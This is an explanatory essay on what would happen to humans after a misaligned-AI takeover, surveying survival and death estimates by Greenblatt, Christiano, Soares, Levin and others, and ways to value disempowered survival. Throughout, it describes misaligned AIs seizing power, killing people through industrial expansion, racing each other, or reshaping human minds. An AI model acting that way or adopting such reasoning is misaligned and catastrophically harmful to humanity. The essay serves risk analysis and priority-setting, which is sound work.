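# Should the chance that a misaligned AI would spare humanity change alignment priorities?

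## What could happen to humans after an AI takeover, and how likely survival is thought to be

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and no known method guarantees that training will give a system the goals its developers intended. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Many AI safety researchers worry that misaligned AIs could take control of the world once they outperform people at most tasks. They agree much less about what would happen to people after that. Some expect everyone to die, while others think the AIs would more likely leave humans alive and powerless.

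The disagreement affects how people might divide money and careers between two kinds of work on AI risk. Prevention lowers the probability of an AI takeover, for example through better tests for hidden goals. Mitigation makes the outcome better for humans if a takeover happens, for example by training an AI so that it still objects to killing people even if its other goals go wrong. Mitigation would be useless if every takeover ended in extinction no matter what anyone did beforehand. If humans have a fair chance of surviving one, mitigation could help, and a takeover, though awful, might not mean losing everything.

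Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety non-profit, doubts that moderate disagreements about the chance that humans would survive an AI takeover should change what anyone does (*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Redwood Research, 2025). Whether he is right depends partly on which outcome people are estimating.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the future of Earth's civilisation. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Extinction is the death of every human. Humans are "spared" if the AIs, for whatever reason, leave or keep them alive after a takeover.

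Disempowered people could live very different lives. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Under domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good daily lives, for example because they cannot find food and shelter or form friendships. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. People could in principle suffer disenfranchisement alone, and still eat well and raise children.

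Bales also points out that extinction would end human influence, and that disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely. People who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions that shape the world. After a takeover they would not, which would remove a safeguard against extinction. Humanity could therefore survive the takeover itself and still die out later. Greenblatt allows for this by counting as extinction any case in which the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

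Writers do not always distinguish disempowerment from extinction. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example of what that could mean. Anyone who treats the probability of disempowerment as the probability of extinction will overstate the risk of extinction. The difference can be large. Greenblatt, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the probability of extinction at perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

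Let *p* be the probability of a takeover, *s* the probability that humanity survives one, and *f* the expected share of people who survive one. Let *v* be the value of humanity's survival after a takeover, on a scale where 0 is extinction and 1 is humans keeping control. It is easy to confuse *s* with *f*. If an AI kept ten thousand people in an enclosure and killed the rest, humanity would have survived, but only about one in 800,000 people would be alive.

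### How the definition of takeover moves the estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts an outcome as a takeover only if AIs seize effectively all power, go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and are not controlled by any other human group. He excludes cases where the AIs acquired that power through payment or trade with humans and then largely kept their side of the deals. He also excludes futures in which digital successors of humanity, such as computer emulations of human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

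A year earlier, in a short forum post, Greenblatt defined takeover more loosely. It counted if misaligned AIs acquired most of the influence and power over the future, even by entirely legal means. For instance, AIs might obtain some form of personhood and property rights and then become extremely wealthy.

The choice matters because lawful takeovers are probably the gentler ones. AIs that bought their way to power had no war to fight, and they have shown some disposition to keep agreements. Adding such cases raises *p* and lowers the death rate per takeover. Some invented numbers show by how much. Say there is a 20% chance of a forcible seizure, in which half of all people would die, and a further 5% chance of a lawful takeover, in which 5% would die. On the narrow definition *p* is 20% and *f* is 50%. On the broad definition *p* is 25%, and expected deaths, as a share of humanity, are

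20% × 50% + 5% × 5% = 10.25%.

Dividing by the 25% chance of a takeover gives a 41% death rate per takeover, so *f* is now 59%, though only the definition has changed. Taking *p* from a writer who uses the broad definition and *f* from one who uses the narrow definition would give 25% × 50% = 12.5%, which overstates expected deaths by more than a fifth.

The definition of takeover as gaining "effectively all power, by any route" falls between Greenblatt's two definitions. His 2025 death estimate is therefore probably a little too high for this definition, and by how much depends on how likely lawful takeovers are.

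### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to answer the view that an AI that held all the power but was indifferent to humans would have no reason to bother with them. Soares is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about AI.

Soares assumes an AI that could use more resources to further its goals. Such an AI would harvest the usable energy in Earth's living matter as well as the Sun's vastly larger supply, as long as the living matter held more energy than it took to collect. If the AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors (a structure called a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI did nothing to them directly.

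Soares's second reason is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. He thinks disassembling people would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on the post replied that watching them would also take few resources, since even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what human bodies already use. That reply seems right for an AI with an industrial economy, but it doesn't address the first reason.

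Greenblatt reaches the same conclusion from a less exotic starting point. An AI in control of the planet would probably expand industry very quickly, which could boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy and materials, or eventually dismantle the Earth. Humans would die as a by-product. In a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise found the idea that rapid industrialisation would wreck Earth's climate more important and more intuitively plausible than the Dyson sphere.

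Greenblatt gives little weight to the possibility that an AI would not want to expand, whether because it disliked change or was content with little. If several AIs hold some power and even one of them wants to expand fast, the expansion will happen unless the others coordinate or fight to stop it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubts this possibility, because companies keep selecting for systems that push hard on difficult problems. A company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would regard that AI as a failure and build another.

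People who expect humans to survive an AI takeover and people who expect extinction agree that humans would die if the AI had total power and were totally indifferent to them.

### Why a very small motive might be enough

They disagree about how far from total indifference an AI would have to be to spare humanity. The answer depends on what the AI would give up by keeping people alive, and most of that loss would come from delay. The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the later an AI starts expanding into space, the fewer it can reach. Greenblatt estimates that a one-year delay would lose about one part in 10 billion of the resources ultimately available, which implies about one part in 120 billion for a month.

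In the later notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping physical humans alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Doing so would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Preserving the Earth as a habitable planet would take more, though still probably less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software might take only a trillionth. Christiano similarly guesses that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone.

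Christiano then compares these fractions with what humans spend on things they barely care about. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI has anything close to the range of minor preferences that humans have, it seems plausible that it would give a trillionth of its resources to the species that built it.

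"Caring a little" could mean two things, however. An AI might be willing to give up a small share of everything it has, and a billionth would be small enough. Or it might place a small fixed value on human lives, so that it prefers humans alive but would rather have one more galaxy. A reader replying to Greenblatt's notes gave an example in which the AI assigns −1 to killing a living person and +1,000 to a star it can use as it likes. Killing 8 billion people would then total −8 billion, as bad for the AI as losing 8 million stars. This AI would give up the Solar System many times over to avoid killing them. It would not give up the whole reachable universe, and it would have no reason to give humans anything beyond what keeps them alive.

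The motive could come from training, if some of the concern for people that developers tried to instil survives in a distorted form. Greenblatt also mentions trade with distant civilisations that care about humans, and the AI's suspicion that it may be in a simulation whose makers are watching its behaviour. Both are more speculative and depend on the AI's goals giving it a reason to respond.

Being spared for a billionth of the AI's resources could still be grim. Greenblatt notes that a very weak motive need not stop the AI from boiling the oceans while it keeps people in a shelter. Even the weak motive can also fail to save people, and he lists three ways in which it might:

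- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay now costs it far more than a month's worth of distant galaxies. (Greenblatt observes that impatient AIs also have less reason to take over, and more reason to accept a deal from humans.)
- Several AIs are racing one another and cannot coordinate, and whichever of them stops to protect people loses a substantial share of the winnings.
- The AI never gets round to it. Human organisations are notoriously bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, and an AI could have the same weakness.

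Christiano thinks the race between AIs is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would barely set back an entire civilisation, but it could seriously harm one party to a war. The estimate that sparing humanity would take a billionth of available resources applies to AIs as a group, and a single AI in a hurry may have to give up a much larger share.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

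Greenblatt puts numbers on these considerations, starting with industrial expansion. He estimates a chance of perhaps 85% that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a chance of about 20% that such a motive would fail. Together, these give a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68) that the motive exists and is enough.

There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a motive large enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. Such a motive would probably override impatience or competition, so the 20% drops to about 15%, and 0.85 × 0.85 comes to 72%. The possibility that the AI does not want to expand quickly raises this slightly, leaving about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people. That 25% includes a 15% chance that expansion kills everyone.

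Greenblatt next adds AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing, and then adds deaths from the takeover itself, since killing may help an AI win or hold power.

| Cause | Chance that it causes extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| AIs that want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
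| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The three extinction figures combine to 23% or 24%, depending on how one treats the overlap, and Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases humanity survives, but he thinks about 35% of people die. Expected deaths are therefore

25% × 100% + 75% × 35% = 51%,

or about half of everyone alive. In the notation above, *s* is about 75% and *f* about 50%.

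Greenblatt does not show how he reached the 35%, but his other numbers roughly yield it. Industrial expansion accounts for about 14 percentage points of deaths outside the extinction cases, or 16% of the people in the remaining 85% of cases. The takeover itself accounts for about 20 points in the 95% of cases where it does not kill everyone, or 21% of the people in those cases. If the two risks are independent, about 34% of people die from one or the other, and AIs that want to kill people add another point or two.

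In these figures, "death" covers more than death in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains without their informed consent so that they approved of everything it did. He would also count people whose minds the AI copied into software, if they would object on reflection. About half of the expected deaths fall in futures where humanity survives. On these numbers, a typical future of that kind includes the death of more than a third of the world's population, or roughly 2.8 billion people.

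The result depends almost entirely on the 85% figure. If that figure were 15% and the others stayed the same, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough would fall from 72% to 13%.

### The case that the motive would be missing

The reader who supplied the example of the stars would make nearly that replacement. That reader put the chance of the AI caring even a little at 10–15% at most, and the chance that training produces the right kind of care at only about 1%. The argument is that a great deal of alignment work has to go right for an AI to value actual humans in a way that holds up once it is superintelligent, and if that much had gone right, there would probably have been no takeover. Takeovers happen in the worlds where training worked worst, so the AIs in those worlds are the least likely to have any kindness toward humans.

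This is a good reason for an estimate below 85%, but a weaker reason for one as low as 15%, because it relies on the assumption that alignment either nearly works or fails completely. Training might well produce an AI that wants the universe for itself and also has an aversion to killing people that is too faint to prevent a takeover.

Soares does expect the failure to be close to complete. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he holds that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He does not argue this at length there, but he explains more in the discussion. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans", and he expects it to satisfy that preference by building an optimised imitation. He suggests that people who set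 out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste, and so end up with something different from the nature they began with. An AI that cared about something like humans could similarly alter or replace the actual humans.

Yudkowsky argues against a simpler hope, that AIs will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. An AI that enclosed the Sun would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy if it left a hole for Earth's sunlight. That fraction is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for this sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would still say no unless he wanted something that the $77 would buy.

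Offering to trade with a superintelligence would not help either. David Ricardo showed that a country can gain by trading with a neighbour that is worse at producing everything, but his theorem assumes the neighbour continues to exist. It does not show that people can use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with the same sunlight after getting rid of them. Similarly, horses once did useful work, but after cars arrived it was no longer profitable to keep feeding all of them.

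Yudkowsky says explicitly that his point is narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, and whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted one. Similarly, an AI that wanted humans alive would not even need a large Solar System. At 100 watts each, 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The comparison therefore refutes arguments based only on the size of the Solar System, but it does little to weaken Greenblatt's and Christiano's claim that the AI would probably want to keep humans alive.

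Yudkowsky observes that if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, his money would run out before he had paid for three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. Likewise, an AI that devoted a small share of its resources to odd causes would help humans only if humans were among those causes. Christiano replies that humanity would not be a random candidate, because it created the AI, has dealt with it from the start, and mattered a great deal to what happened. He thinks there are many plausible ways an AI could end up caring slightly about such a civilisation, for good or ill, and he accuses Soares and Yudkowsky of wildly overconfident models of how advanced AIs will think. His reply seems fair, but humanity's prominence only makes an AI more likely to have some attitude to humans, which may not be one they would welcome.

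Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky gives a figure for survival in these two pieces. MIRI has stated that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Soares is a little less absolute in conversation, where he does not claim to be highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity, such as on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He does think it unlikely that humans would survive confined to the Solar System.

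### Other estimates, and what they count

Christiano's estimate is often compared with Greenblatt's, but they measure different things. Christiano thinks that a takeover is "reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths", with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. This is the chance that deaths pass a threshold, whereas Greenblatt's 50% is the expected share of people who would die. A 50% chance of billions of deaths could mean an expected loss of one-eighth of humanity, if two billion would die, or half, if all 8 billion would. Another commenter in the same thread gives a 50% chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone, which implies a one-in-three chance of extinction. The commenter later added that mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely.

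John Clark Levin gave a much higher figure in a 2026 response to Greenblatt (Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*). He expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He assigns 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. Given a takeover, he puts the expected death toll at around 89% of people.

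Part of Levin's case is that people would fight back. For billions to die only as a side effect of industry, the AI would need an oddly balanced preference for sparing humans, strong enough that it disarms them without killing them but too weak to stop it from boiling the oceans. Levin thinks humans who saw this coming would resist desperately, and would either win early or provoke the AI into exterminating them. He also argues that human defences tend to hold and then collapse all at once. For example, hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they have too many patients, and an army protects its civilians from massacre until it loses.

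Levin's third argument is an analogy with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would leave half the passengers alive. Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as coolly as the one in Greenblatt's argument. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona, and that an AI in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

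The argument about irrationality is a useful corrective. The case that an AI would spare humanity because this takes few resources assumes that the AI acts sensibly on even its smallest preferences. The argument from resistance is weaker, because it fits an AI that is only somewhat stronger than the humans it faces. Christiano expects that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce humanity to a negligible nuisance for much less than a trillionth of its resources, and an AI that far ahead would not need to exterminate anyone to stay safe. Investigators can study thousands of airliner crashes, but nobody knows how the possible aims and abilities of superintelligences are distributed, so nobody can tell whether the middle is narrow.

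Levin's 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. He does not show the calculation, but the figure comes out if the takeovers are the 29% and the 8% together, with about half of all people dying in the second group:

(29 + 4) / 37 = 89%.

On that reading, a takeover in which almost nobody dies counts toward the 63%, along with every future without a takeover, so it cannot lower the average. If such takeovers made up 10 of those 63 points, the same beliefs would give 33/47, or 70%. Some of the difference between Levin and Greenblatt is real disagreement about half-measures, and some may come from how they classify outcomes.

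All of these figures, including the 85%, the 29% and the "more like 50%", are judgements, with no experiments or past takeovers to base them on. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and Levin describes the topic in nearly the same words. Agreement between the numbers is weak evidence, because the people who produced them read and answer one another. It is sensible to try several values of *s* and *f*, from close to zero, as MIRI's statement implies, up to Greenblatt's 75% and 50%, and see whether the decision changes. Both *s* and *f* count a person in a sealed shelter on a ruined planet the same as a person living freely on an intact one.

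## Deciding how much survival without power is worth

*v* measures how good life would be for the survivors of a takeover, on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (humans keep control). A reader who sets *v* at 0.9 thinks a takeover that humanity survives would destroy a tenth of the value at stake. At 0.001, such a takeover would be almost as bad as extinction, and a negative *v* means that survival would be worse than extinction.

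People who agree on every fact about a future can still disagree about how good it is, so more evidence about AI would not settle the number. The scale also gives no value to the AIs' own flourishing. Anyone who thinks it matters a lot should score every takeover higher, including those in which all humans die.

### Nesov's three levels

In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, sorts futures into eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. His test for eutopia, or "good place", is whether humans can keep growing. People who want to become more than human must have the resources and freedom to do so, with no hard ceiling on how much they can matter in the long run.

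Some futures that sound generous fail this test. AIs might let a few former humans grow very powerful but give them only ornamental roles. AIs might also stop people from running their minds on faster hardware, or let them die of old age against their will. Nesov accepts that growth could be as hard as world-class success is today, and nobody would have to pursue it. People who prefer to stay ordinary biological humans should have reasonable resources too.

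Disempowerment is the middle level, and Nesov complains that people keep confusing it with one of the extremes. Some take it to imply extinction. Others imagine a good outcome, partly because many people already feel both powerless and fine. Two people can therefore argue over whether humanity will "survive" or is "doomed" while expecting the same future. The confusion also makes it easy to answer a warning that AIs will end human control by saying they would probably keep people alive, which doesn't address the warning.

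### If people alive now are what matters

After an AI takeover, a forty-year-old with two children might live much as she did before, keeping her home, her friends and her work while her children grow up. The AI would decide what happens to the rest of the galaxy, but she was never going to decide that herself. On a present-people view, she would still have most of what she stood to lose, so *v* is high.

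This assumes that the AI would let people live well. Nesov defends that premise in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that a mature superintelligence would be short of matter and energy, but never of skill or technology. Once it had set aside some resources for humans, turning those resources into a good place to live would take only a fraction more. He admits that this works only if the AI cares at least slightly about humanity. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is less hopeful, calling it possible but very hard to plan for a future that humans do not control and make it a good one.

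Even on this view, *v* has to allow for the dead. On Greenblatt's figures about 35% of people die in the futures where humanity survives, so *v* would be no higher than 0.65 even if every survivor lived as well as before. (Anyone who builds these deaths into *v* should not subtract them again through *f*.)

Another objection is that the top of the scale may be very high for people alive now. If humans keep control of superintelligent AI, it might cure most diseases and stop ageing. Suppose that would give the forty-year-old another 1,000 healthy years, while an AI that left her alone would leave her the usual 40. If each year is worth the same, *v* is 40/1,000, or 0.04. If only three in ten human-controlled futures delivered the medicine in time, and she got the usual 40 years in the rest, the average would be 328 years and *v* would be about 0.12, still far below "most of what was at stake".

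The best reply is that value does not add up year by year like this. Few people think an ordinary long life is only a twenty-fifth as good as one twenty-five times as long. An AI that cared enough to keep people alive might also share its medicine, since that would take very little of its resources. Still, someone who wants advanced AI mainly to extend the lives of people alive today should not rate a future highly if the AI merely leaves them alone.

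### If most of the value lies in the long future

Nesov estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. On a long-term view, their fate matters far more than that of one planet. A spared humanity would have only a tiny fraction of them, however well it lived.

Philosophers who take this view usually worry about existential catastrophe, which is a wider idea than extinction. Bales quotes Nick Bostrom's definition from *Superintelligence* (2014), on which existential risks include extinction and other events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On both definitions, a takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. The definitions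 differ over whether the AIs' own potential counts, because AIs are Earth-originating intelligent life but not part of humanity in the ordinary sense.

Neither definition implies that *v* = 0. "Existential catastrophe" is a yes-or-no label, so it can apply to two futures even when one is much better than the other.

Nesov explains why even perfect technology would not make up for a small share. A given amount of matter can only do so much computing, and only so much matter fits around one star before signals between its parts become slow. A person who wanted to grow to match the strongest AIs would run into these limits. A small share would also run out sooner once the stars have burned out, forcing a civilisation to shrink or end. He adds that humanity could take its time, since waiting a thousand years to build AIs safely might give it far more than a small share received within ten years.

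The obvious objection to this view is that it treats the survival of 8 billion people as negligible. David Matolcsi makes this objection in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), where he argues that AIs might spare people because a future human civilisation could reward them for it. Soares had doubted that such a civilisation would give this reward, since it might get more value from using the resources itself. Matolcsi answers that anyone who reasons like this basically cares only about humanity's cosmic potential, and should stop telling people that AI will kill their children as if that were the point.

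He is right to ask for candour, but a tiny *v* does not show that someone is indifferent to the children, because *v* is a ratio. A person can value saving 8 billion people enormously and value the reachable universe vastly more. Their *v* would be close to zero, but they would still sacrifice a great deal for humanity to survive rather than go extinct.

### How returns to resources set *v*

These two valuations differ largely because they assume that value grows with resources at different rates. With linear returns, twice the resources means twice the value, as it would for someone who counted happy lives and thought each new one as good as the last. With diminishing returns, each additional unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Three simple curves show how much this matters.

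Let *R* be the energy humans keep, measured in multiples of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If 4 billion galaxies are within reach and each has 100 billion stars like the Sun, the total available, *M*, is roughly 9 × 10²⁹ in the same units. The linear curve is *R*/*M*. The logarithmic curve is ln(1 + *R*)/ln(1 + *M*), on which every doubling of *R* adds about the same amount once *R* is large. The last curve, *R*/(1 + *R*), levels off so early that the sunlight reaching Earth is enough for half of all possible value.

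| What humans keep | Linear | Logarithmic | Levels off early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| All of the Sun's energy | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.31 | Almost 1 |
| One galaxy | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.68 | Almost 1 |
| A tenth of everything | 0.1 | 0.97 | Almost 1 |

The same Earth, with the same people on it, can score 10⁻³⁰ or 0.5, depending on the curve. The logarithmic curve is less of a compromise than it looks, because its scores depend on the choice of unit. If the unit is the Sun's whole output instead of Earth's share of it, keeping the Sun scores only about 0.015.

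Soares may think that value grows faster than linearly with resources. Matolcsi quotes his guess that one big universe is "more than twice as Fun as two small universes", on the grounds that people enjoy themselves more together than in separate rooms. This would hardly change the score of Earth, which is already close to zero on the linear curve, but it would lower the score of a generous share. If value grew with the square of resources, a tenth of everything would be worth 0.01 instead of 0.1.

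On the linear view, *v* depends almost entirely on the chance that the AI is generous, not on whether it spares the Earth. Greenblatt guessed that there was a 30% chance the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. If a thousandth went to things humans valued in those cases, the expected share would be about 0.0003, which is more than 10²⁶ times what Earth alone would contribute.

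People who doubt that humans would use the universe well should also raise *v*, since 1 stands for what human control would lead to, including wars and dictators. This makes little difference on the linear curve. If humans would waste 99% of everything, Earth's score rises a hundredfold, but only to 10⁻²⁸.

### Whether self-government matters in itself

Humans spared by an AI might have food, medicine and children but still live at its discretion. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be disastrous even if the AI were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. It can dominate without ever interfering. For example, an owner who gives a dog the run of the house still dominates it, because the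 dog has that freedom only with the owner's permission.

A government has power over its citizens too. Pettit thinks this power is compatible with freedom only if they can contest its decisions, and Sparrow adds that they must be able to overthrow it as a last resort. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans living under a superintelligence would fail it, because they would always have a reason to keep the AI pleased with them.

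Luck (2024) gives the main reply in *Freedom, AI and God*. He argues that if Sparrow is right, people should also hope that God does not exist, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could remove God from power. Many people who value freedom would not accept that. Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons for thinking a friendly AI would dominate us also apply to God. He therefore rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free, rather than the claim that a friendly AI would dominate us.

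To show why, Luck describes a future in which humanity grows decadent with a friendly AI's help and decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that cannot act against human interests would let the massacre happen, while one that can would prevent it. Luck thinks the second outcome is plainly better, even though the AI in it dominates us. He also points out that parents dominate their children, who would lack adequate care if parents lost that power. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", or as free as they can be while something could still interfere for the right reasons. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly argues that losing the freedom to behave badly, for instance by favouring one's own tribe, is not always a loss.

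Luck shows that domination need not be bad in every case, but his conclusion applies only to the right kind of ruler. He is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would qualify, and a misaligned AI that had seized power from its makers is a much worse candidate. To qualify, it would have to be good as well as clever. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that an AI that recognised moral truths might not act on them. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, object that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and worse if they don't.

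Nesov argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that a superintelligence could foresee someone's choices or carry them out without taking away that person's influence over them, just as people still make decisions even though the laws of physics carry out everything they do. This answers the fear that nothing people did would matter any more, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's concern, because a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could change its mind about what to allow.

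Sparrow's argument also makes it less clear what the top of the scale should represent, because he objects to friendly superintelligence as well as the hostile kind. Nesov expects that if humanity has a future at all, it will live under superintelligent governance, with or without a takeover. Suppose self-government is half of what makes a free future valuable, and the survivors of a takeover keep four-fifths of the other half. They score 0.4 compared with a free humanity, but 0.8 compared with a humanity that has already lost its self-government to a friendly superintelligence. Since 1 stands for humans keeping control, 0.4 is the right figure, but a reader who thinks friendly rule is the best available alternative should use 0.8.

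### When survival could be worse than extinction

On a suffering-focused view, avoiding severe suffering comes before creating happiness. Extinction would end human suffering, whereas a spared humanity could suffer for as long as the AI kept it alive. If such suffering seems likely enough or bad enough, *v* is negative.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* contains the best reason to think that an AI that spared humanity would be unlikely to make people suffer. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of being useful to humans, and conquerors historically treated conquered peoples badly for similar reasons. A technologically mature AI would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to put them in situations that happened to hurt them.

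That is a good argument about suffering as a by-product of exploitation, but people could suffer in other ways. For example, one AI might hurt them to put pressure on another AI that cared about them. Also, an AI that was indifferent to humans would probably kill them, so survivors would mostly live under AIs that had some interest in them, and that interest might be unhealthy. Soares worries that an AI could care about "something kinda like humans", in which case it might keep people alive and then keep adjusting them. The chance of terrible treatment is therefore higher among futures where humanity survives than among takeovers in general, though nobody knows how high.

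Critics of the suffering-focused view point out that most people in harsh conditions still want to live. A strict version of the view may also not fit a scale that puts extinction at 0 and human control at 1. Human control would involve severe suffering too, so a strict believer might prefer extinction even to that. A milder version gives severe suffering great weight without letting it override everything else. Someone who holds it can use the scale and give the worst futures large negative scores.

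Survival might also be worse than extinction if the AI altered people against their will, even if they never suffered. Someone who thinks the original people are gone would score this outcome at 0, as Greenblatt in effect does when he counts them as dead. Someone who thinks it is a further wrong to make people's own minds serve whoever defeated them would score it below 0.

### Matolcsi's price list

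Most writers on the subject count survival without power as either a good outcome or a bad one. Matolcsi instead assigns different values to different kinds of survival. In his scenario, humanity solves alignment and ends up with a large part of the universe. It could then run many simulations of societies about to build very capable AI, realistic enough that an AI that had just taken over could not tell whether it was in one. The simulators would reward the AI with planets in the real universe if it changed its own code so that it would never harm humans and left them free on Earth for at least a billion years. A misaligned AI that took over the real Earth would then have a reason to treat humans the same way, because it might be in such a simulation.

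Whether that would work is a separate question from what the outcomes are worth. Matolcsi would pay:

- 10 planets for leaving humans alone, less an amount in proportion to how many the AI killed during the takeover
- 2 planets if at least some human population survived permanently and in freedom
- 2 planets at most if the AI killed everyone physically but ran their uploaded minds, and only if his advisers assured him that the copies had experiences like those of the originals
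- a further 10 planets for improvements to Earth that he would approve of in the future and that its inhabitants did not really object to.

Matolcsi values the survival of a small, free remnant of humanity at 2 planets, a fifth of the value he assigns to everyone surviving. If only the number of survivors mattered, a small remnant would be worth almost nothing, so nearly all of that value must come from the survival of humanity as such. He assigns a low value to uploads because of what he calls the conservative, common-sense factions of his moral views, according to which people should stay physically alive.

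The list has no price for humans keeping control, so it can only set an upper limit on *v*. It prices an improved Earth at 20 planets and being left alone at 10. Anyone who accepts those prices as values, and thinks human control is at least as good as an improved Earth under an AI, must put being left alone at 0.5 or less and the free remnant at 0.1 or less. But the prices are incentives, and Matolcsi may be offering more for improvements than he thinks they are worth.

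He also admits he is torn. His utilitarian side has no interest in the deal, because it gives up more than one planet in a world where humanity wins for every planet it saves in a world where humanity loses. But he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and that part of him is happy to accept the deal.

### Five fixed cases

Scoring particular futures is an easier way to choose *v* than thinking about survival in general. The scores below are rough suggestions. Except for the zoo and the uploads, they assume that the takeover itself kills nobody. The table has no column for the long-term view with linear returns because all five cases would score about 0 on it.

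| Case | People alive now | Self-government | Avoiding severe suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth left free for a billion years | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Near 0, above or below |
| A few humans kept as in a zoo | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Below 0 if their keeper is careless |
| Happy lives but no more children | 0.4 to 0.7 | About 0.1 | About 0 |
| Uploads on a small server | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 | Anywhere from 0 to far below |
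| People reshaped to approve of the AI | 0 or below | Below 0 | About 0 if they are content |

With a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, a billion years on Earth would hold about 10¹⁷ human lives, roughly a million times as many as there have been so far. Someone can therefore care a great deal about future generations and still regard this outcome as a success, unless they think value keeps growing in step with the number of lives. The outcome fails Nesov's test because humanity could never grow beyond one planet. It also fails Sparrow's, even though Matolcsi's AI would only stop people from wiping themselves out, which Luck could call interference for the right reasons.

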